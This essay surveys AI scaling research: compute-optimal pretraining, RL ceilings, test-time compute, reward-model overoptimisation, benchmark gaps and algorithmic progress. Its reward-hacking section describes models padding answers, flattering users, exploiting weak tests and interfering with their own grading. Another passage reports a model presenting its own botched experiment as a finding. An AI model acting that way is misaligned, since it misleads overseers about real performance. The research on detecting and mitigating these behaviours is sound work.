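Pretraining has no equivalent of winning a game, but its loss falls with compute in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from less text.

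An influential study from 2020 advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which took about as much compute to train but had four times as many parameters and used about a fifth as much text.

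The advice was sound, but the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots on a graph and fitted the formula again:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

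The original fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, and rounding β to two digits made the error worse. One clue was the original team's narrow uncertainty ranges, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published constants also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20 and the corrected constants give about 20. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), this ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because α and β are almost equal, so parameters and text bring similar returns.

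The corrected formula implies that a model with a better balance of size and training data could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. This is a simple form of algorithmic progress, because developers gained it by dividing the same compute budget differently.

### Ten times the compute for Chinchilla

For a model of Chinchilla's size, the constants published in 2022 give a reducible loss of

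406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

Ten times the compute allows about 3.2 (√10) times as many parameters and tokens. The first term then falls to 0.056 and the second to 0.118, for a total reducible loss of about 0.17. With the corrected constants, the reducible loss falls from about 0.157 to 0.104. By either calculation, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

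Each further tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the reductions shrink. With the corrected constants, the first three reductions would be 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023, and halving the reducible loss would take about 50 times the compute. The total loss falls proportionally less, from 1.97 to 1.92 (under 3%) with the first tenfold increase, because most of it comes from the unpredictability of text.

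The remaining reducible loss depends on E, which is hard to estimate. The correction raised E by 0.12, nearly as much as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the corrected formula. The formula also becomes less reliable outside the range of the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fitted the original experiments well overall. But when researchers fitted it only to the smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, its errors grew with the gap in compute, which reached a factor of 50. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 170 times as much compute as Chinchilla did.

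### What a falling loss means for capability

A small reduction in loss can come with a large gain in capability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets 2% of steps wrong will finish 13% of the time, and one that gets 1% wrong will finish 37% of the time. A large reduction in loss can also come with little gain on a task, because the model may have improved mainly on text unrelated to it.

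Researchers have usually predicted test scores in two stages, by estimating the loss from the compute and then the score from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, instead predicted scores directly from training compute. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they found that

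−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and C is the training compute. A and α are constants for each benchmark, unrelated to those in the Chinchilla law.

This formula produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose that α is 0.3, so that ten times the compute roughly halves −log Q. A model that starts with 1% of answers right would then improve as follows:

| Training compute | Right answers | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
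|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – |
| 10 | 10% | 9 points |
| 100 | 32% | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 56% | 25 points |
| 10,000 | 75% | 19 points |
| 100,000 | 87% | 12 points |

Diminishing returns in loss therefore don't imply that the next increase in compute will improve a test score by less than the last one did. The size of the improvement depends on where the model is on the curve. The flattening near the top is also weak evidence about capability in general, because scores can't exceed 100% and the same model might be just starting to improve on a harder test.

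Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to smaller runs and used it to predict scores for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics. In a separate comparison, two-stage predictions, which estimate the loss first and then the score from it, had errors about three times as large because small errors in the loss led to larger errors in the score.

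Compute helps only if the training data covers the subject. Models trained on a general collection of web text improved at general questions, but their scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points better than guessing. Their method can therefore predict how quickly an ability will improve once it has appeared, but it is poor at predicting when a new one will appear. A factor of 6.7 is small compared with the increases in compute that long-range forecasts assume.

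### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

RL also produces S-shaped curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how well models solve mathematics problems as RL continues. They fitted the curve

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

where C is the compute spent on RL, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and s is the steepness. Their best method, ScaleRL, had a steepness of about 2. At that value, a model gets 10% of the gain by a third of C_mid and 90% by three times C_mid. Most of the improvement comes within a ninefold range of compute, and after that the model needs something other than more of the same training.

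Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and later results followed it closely up to 100,000 chip-hours.

Some changes to the method raised the ceiling. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of the method. Letting the model reason for up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Other changes mainly helped the model reach about the same ceiling sooner. For example, sending each update straight to the chips generating answers reduced the time they spent idle.

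Short experiments can favour a method with a lower ceiling. Suppose two methods start at 20% and have a steepness of 2. The first has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1, and the second has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 2. With one unit of compute, the first method leads 35% to 28%. With ten units, the second leads 58% to 50%.

But a ceiling doesn't depend on each choice separately. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from ScaleRL, most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even the change in precision, which had helped so much earlier, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Each ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of problems, not to RL in general.

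### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

RL improves a model more when the model is better pretrained. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess, which let them control everything the models learned. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on puzzles.

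The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would play after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. When the total compute budget was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining worked best, but the best share for RL grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on mathematical text, also improved faster during RL after longer pretraining.

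As in the comparisons with evolution strategies, RL improved the models' first attempts but, in the larger models, barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining was often a better way to raise that chance. On hard puzzles, RL also led the models to choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen before, though it sometimes reinforced wrong moves too. RL therefore did more than favour answers the models could already find.

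These models are tiny by current standards, so the best shares may not apply to the largest language models. The direction of the result is still useful for forecasting, because if pretraining and RL make each other more productive, a forecast that extends only one of the two curves will miss some of the progress.

### Spending more compute on each answer

After training, developers can get better answers from a model by running it longer on each one. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's final network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185.

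A language model can write a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and over 99% in 500. These gains are useful only if somebody can tell which attempt is right, which is much harder for a business plan than for a formal proof.

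Developers should train a model differently if it will make many attempts at each problem. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers deliberately train many small models on far more text, because small models take less compute to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the Chinchilla law to include the compute used by repeated attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. The paper's calculations favour much smaller models, trained on much more text, than Chinchilla's ratio would give.

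Training such models confirmed this, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the advice for large models is an extrapolation. That advice also relies on counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right.

Charts can make the gains from longer reasoning look larger than they are. Companies usually plot scores against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same amount. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the chart shows a steady upward line, even though gaining 30 points takes 1,000 times as much compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that repeating attempts and keeping the best one also produces a nearly straight line over much of the range. A straight line is therefore not evidence that a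 model reasons efficiently.

The essay's main example was OpenAI's o3, which scored far higher on a set of visual puzzles than its predecessor o1 had only months earlier. The best result used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1 and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for a person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. At the time, the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take about five years. Forethought concluded that the result showed what would later become affordable, and that it was a mistake to treat it as a few months of ordinary progress.

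A better comparison would test both models with the same amount of compute. If the new model's curve of score against compute is the old curve shifted to the left, it reaches the same scores with less compute. A steeper curve or a higher ceiling is a bigger advance, because it makes additional compute more valuable. On a set of AI research tasks, human experts' scores rose more steeply with extra time than those of the language models of 2024.

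The curves for Hex, pretraining and RL also have logarithmic compute axes, so the speed of progress they imply depends on how fast compute grows. In the figures Alexander used, effective compute for training grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer moves one tenfold step along the axis each year, and a straight line on the chart means steady annual progress. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the same step would take more than three years. A user who wants the same gain immediately through longer reasoning has to pay ten times as much for every answer.

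## When a stronger push on a measure stops improving the real goal

The scaling experiments show how fast extra compute improves a score. In a board game the score is also the goal, but in most useful work no program can directly measure the goal, such as whether advice is sound or a research plan is worth following. Developers therefore train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as another model's rating. Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If it applies strongly to AI training, real ability could rise much more slowly than scores, and too much optimisation pressure could even make a system worse.

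A deceptive objective misleads a search from the start, whereas a proxy usually works well at first and fails only once the search has moved far from ordinary candidates.

### Choosing the best answer with a flawed grader

Suppose a model writes n answers to a question and a grader picks the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect grader's score equals the quality. A noisy grader adds a random error that varies as much as the quality does. On average,

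winner's quality = winner's score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

which here is half the score. The best of 100 answers scores about 3.5, but its quality is only about 1.8. Choosing from more answers still helps, because half of a rising score also rises.

Now give the noisy grader a blind spot. One answer in 1,000 has some feature that earns it a score of 10, although its true quality is −2. The average quality of the chosen answer is then:

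| Answers to choose from | Perfect grader | Noisy grader | Noisy grader with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | −2.0 |

A developer who checked 100 random answers by hand would miss the blind spot about 90% of the time. A search through 1,000 answers would hit it 63% of the time, and a search through 10,000 would almost always hit it.

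Researchers call the loss from random error "regressional" and the failure on unusual candidates "extremal". Extremal failure can come from a rule that was right for ordinary cases. If longer answers were better in a grader's training data, the grader may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Pig breeders had a similar problem when selecting for leanness lowered the quality of the meat.

### The gold-model experiment

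Measuring this effect with real people would take a very large number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The ratings from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, counted as the true score. The gold model compared the answers in 100,000 pairs. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on most of these comparisons.

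The researchers then used either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning to push a language model with 1.2 billion parameters towards answers that a proxy rated highly. They used the gold model only to measure the result. As the optimisation pressure grew, the gold model's score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured how far the pressure had moved the model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

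KL = average of ln(new probability of an answer / original probability)

d = √KL

The average is over the answers that the model gives after optimisation. For best-of-n, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a distance d of 2.4. The true score, counted from zero at the start, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

RL: true score = d(α − β ln d)

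Here α reflects how much the true score rises per unit of distance, and β reflects how fast over-optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the true score is α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 answers, with a true score of 1.0. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to about 1,400 answers and raises the score there to 1.25. In the experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so with a larger proxy the true score kept rising under more optimisation and reached a higher peak. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For RL, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so the lower β of a larger proxy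 again moved the peak outwards.

RL moved the model much further than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so d can't be used to compare pressure between the two methods. Replacing the language model with one of 6 billion parameters left the peak at almost the same distance. That is mildly reassuring, but it compares only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for models able to manipulate a grader deliberately. The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people approve of and what they want.

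In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

### How much improvement human feedback can support

More feedback makes a better proxy, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for an idealised case that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

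√(the smaller of ln M and KL)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Pushing KL well beyond ln M therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. By this formula, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain, because ln M has to quadruple.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best true score that each proxy could produce. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and √M only 80.3%. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. If the gain is proportional to ln M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a million comparisons, instead of the trillion required under √ln M. The pattern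 survived when random noise reversed about a third of the verdicts.

The formula covers one starting model and comparisons chosen in advance. Developers can do better by collecting new judgements on the improved model's answers and training a new proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting an RL run into k such rounds would add

β × d × ln k

to the final true score. Ten rounds would add 2.3βd. They derived this from their formula without testing it, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. If it holds, progress on tasks that people have to judge depends on how fast they can supply fresh judgements, and extra chips alone would not bring the same gain.

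### Gaming tests and graders

In RL, gaming (or reward hacking) means that a model raises its score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists known forms, including padding answers, flattering the user and exploiting weak code tests. It also cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which gaming became more strategic as models became more capable. Given those findings, the gold-model experiment's reassuring result about model size is a poor guide to current systems.

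To tell gaming from progress, researchers need a second measurement that the model can't influence. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models trained in a setting where they could interfere with their own grading. The researchers tested the models with that access to count how often the models interfered, and without it to measure real coding ability. Shrinking suspiciously high rewards in proportion to their size worked better than subtracting a fixed penalty, because it reduced the influence of the gamed attempts that were misdirecting training and left low-scoring attempts almost unchanged.

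Fixed penalties can still help. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), increasing the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model cut its rate of gaming from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another, although the model had trained on neither. Removing examples of gaming from the data used to fine-tune the model before RL worked even better. Gaming then stayed near zero throughout the run, and the true reward levelled off at about 0.78. Other remedies also reduced gaming, but they lowered real performance.

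Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, studied how a model's parameters move during training. In mathematics training, the main directions of movement changed far more in runs that ended in reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed the reward hacking and preserved more of the model's real ability.

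Researchers can also repair the reward model that grades the answers. *HARVE* (2026) tested a small edit to the final scoring step of eight public reward models, which can favour length or polish over correctness. It reports that the edit, which needed no retraining, made the models prefer the right answer 21.1 percentage points more often on the kinds of question it targeted. The test material included law and compliance.

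These results suggest that gaming slows progress but doesn't stop it. But most of the remedies need a true score, a known clean run or some way to recognise gaming. Researchers had these because they had built the tasks. A developer training a model to give business advice may have none of them.

### Benchmark scores and hand-graded work

If training improves scores faster than usefulness, benchmarks will exaggerate the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI tested this by giving six models tasks from its own work and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

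An earlier round produced the opposite mismatch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. Yet *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the index gives a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable. Two models can therefore score about the same on the index and very differently on graded work, or the reverse.

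A model that scored 65% met that share of the grading criteria, often the easier ones, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of its work, so the score doesn't mean it saved 65% of the labour. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Someone has to find such a mistake before the rest of the work is useful. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks needing judgement. The researchers had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

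Goodhart's law explains only part of the gap. Hong and colleagues mention that developers sometimes train for the benchmarks, but also that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that they compare new models with old ones instead of with people. Averaging the scores also hides how models differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Readers can't predict from a single number how two such models will compare in a job that needs one subject more than the other.

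The choice of tasks also matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, despite weak software engineering. The 17-point difference is therefore good evidence that the index misses something, but not that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

Benchmark scores in different subjects tend to rise together. This could be because a general ability is improving, but Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* suggests that companies may instead work on many subjects separately and make sure each release improves in all of them. If so, a rising index would be a poor measure of how fast models are improving at work that nobody has trained them for.

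Benchmark scores may rise faster than usefulness, but usefulness has also risen quickly by one measure, the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete acceptably. In October 2025, the best agent's share was only 2.5%, as judged by a panel of 40, according to Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index.

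### Objectives that keep paying off

In the worked example, searching harder kept improving the result when the grader was perfect. Mathematics comes close to having such a grader. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof written in its formal language and rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it looks. More attempts and longer training can therefore produce more correct proofs without the model drifting towards proofs that are persuasive but wrong.

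OpenAI's models proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version. Anthropic has also posted what it presents as a Lean proof, by a Claude model, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Mathematicians had not yet checked it when *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reported it. Earlier that month, Anthropic built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026).

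Scores on problems with exact answers have risen just as steeply. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 solved under 10% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and that its successor Claude Fable 5 later solved 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

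A proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended and that the theorem was worth proving. But they can read one statement much faster than a thousand-page proof, so little is left to human judgement.

Where no exact checker exists, training on a broad range of text gives some of the same protection. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, as a special case of Goodhart's law. Measuring the pretraining loss on held-out text guards against it. No single trick lowers the error on law reports, computer code and chemistry papers alike, so a model has to learn something about each. In the Chinchilla experiments, the loss kept falling as compute grew, with no turning point like the one in the gold-model experiment. Prediction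 error is still a proxy for usefulness, but pushing hard to reduce it has continued to produce more capable models.

Software is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than business advice. A test suite precisely checks the cases it contains, but a program can pass every test and still fail in use. Developers can extend rapid progress to more kinds of work by writing better tests, but they have to keep improving those tests as stronger training exposes gaps in them.

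## What the records of compute, efficiency and training loss show

Records of AI development are the only direct evidence about the largest models, because nobody can afford to train those models repeatedly under different conditions. However, causes are harder to separate in these records than in a controlled experiment.

### How fast computing power has grown

Training compute for notable AI models has doubled about every five months, or grown about 5.3-fold a year, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) summarises. The electrical power needed for training doubled only once a year, so training compute per watt must have grown about 2.6-fold a year. More efficient chips and longer training runs both contribute, though companies can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely.

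The world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's data on chip production. Even that rate is probably too high as a guide to the next few years, because growth in the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has slowed. These quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 they have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

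Growth in total chip capacity lags growth in annual additions. Suppose chipmakers add 1 unit of capacity in the first year, 6 in the second, and 2.5 times the previous year's amount in every later year. The total then grows sevenfold in the second year, 3.1-fold in the third, 2.7-fold in the fourth and 2.6-fold in the fifth. Unless growth in chip production speeds up again, the total will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in annual additions is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

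If the largest training runs kept growing 5.3-fold a year while the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold, the share of capacity used by the largest run would double about every year. If the largest run used 1% of capacity, its counterpart about six years later would need all of it. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so developers have some room to expand. Beyond that, scaling at the same pace would require chip production to accelerate. Epoch AI thinks this would take dramatic economic changes, because investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

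Counting arithmetic operations can also understate growth. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This matters for RL as well as for serving customers, because much of RL consists of running the model to produce attempts.

### Better models without larger training runs

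In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. The industry's largest training runs had probably passed that level in 2025. At the trend's growth rate of 5.3-fold a year, a developer that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would have used more than 5 × 10^26 a year later. Anthropic was among the leading developers throughout 2026, even though most of its models used far less compute than the trend would suggest.

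This is good evidence that training compute alone doesn't determine the pace of progress, though it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. McCandlish said "most", so the largest Claude models may be exceptions, and figures for finished models exclude the compute used in smaller experiments. A developer with more chips can run more of these experiments, and some of the resulting gain appears in the records as better methods.

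### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to train models with an old method and a new one until they reach the same loss. If the old method needs 10^22 FLOP and the new one needs 10^21, the gain is tenfold. Researchers rarely have the money to repeat old training runs at full size, so most estimates rely on statistics instead.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text. To estimate the rate of progress, they fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training text become more effective every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each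 year. The 95% confidence interval was wide, at 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to methods becoming between 5.3 and 1.8 times as efficient each year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

If training compute grows 5.3-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, multiplying the two rates gives about 15-fold annual growth in effective compute. This assumes that a new method brings the same gain at every scale, and there is now evidence against that.

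### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with the main inventions removed and could account for less than a factor of 10. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining inventions contributed less than another factor of 10, which brings the total gain they could explain to under 100-fold.

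Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, a change whose value grows with compute. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. Transformers can use all the earlier tokens at once. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, the transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased. They could explain a total gain of 6,930-fold once they extrapolated this advantage to larger models.

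A made-up example shows how an advantage of this kind builds up. Suppose that an old and a new method reach the same reducible loss with 10^15 FLOP. Above that, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.10 with the old method and C^−0.12 with the new one, where C is the training compute. To match the new method at compute C, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

(C / 10^15)^0.2

| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
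|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP | none |
| 10^18 FLOP | 4 × 10^18 FLOP | 4-fold |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 16-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 63-fold |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP | 160-fold |

The new method would show a fourfold gain when tested with 10^18 FLOP and a 160-fold gain when tested with 10^26 FLOP. Both results would be correct, so a single figure for the rate of algorithmic progress means little without the compute scale at which it was measured.

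Growth in compute can be mistaken for progress in methods. In the example, a developer whose compute grows 5.3-fold a year gains about 40% a year in measured efficiency without inventing anything. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, that gain would fall to 20%. A slowdown in chip production would therefore also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a forecast that accounted only for the slower growth in compute would overestimate progress.

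Most of the 6,930-fold gain is extrapolated, which weakens the finding. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers in small models, then extended the curves to sizes at which nobody has trained an LSTM. They also found that many of the other inventions they tested depended little on scale. Gains since 2023 may therefore depend less on scale, unless developers have found another change as important as the transformer.

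### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Compute and efficiency matter here because they help to lower the loss, which the leading companies rarely published until late 2026. OpenAI published its own that November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to use loss as a shared measure when they agree on limits to development. He argues that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If he is right, the loss is the most direct record of what pressure on a single objective has achieved.

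OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of its own computer code. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss in natural logarithms (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to OpenAI's figures as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 later began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

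The geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens is e^(−loss). It rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76. Small gains per token compound over a long text. Lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 makes a model e^14, or about 1.2 million, times as likely to write a given 100-token passage exactly as the programmer did.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the older rate. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's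 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The older rate averages two quite different periods. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022 and GPT-4 to March 2023, so the loss fell by 0.08 in that year. It then hardly moved until GPT-5.2 in December 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, apart from a dip for the unusually large GPT-4.5. The pace in 2026 is therefore far faster than in the flat years, but only about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

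### Whether two years of work arrived together

A backlog of research would also produce a flat stretch followed by a steep fall. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all of that research at once, on chips it had accumulated in the meantime. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months each, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left enough time for further, possibly overlapping, increases in scale.

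gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. That seems right. The objection doesn't make the progress any less real, since the models did improve. It changes what a forecaster should extend into the future. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to a loss of 0.76 in November 2026 falls by about 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate.

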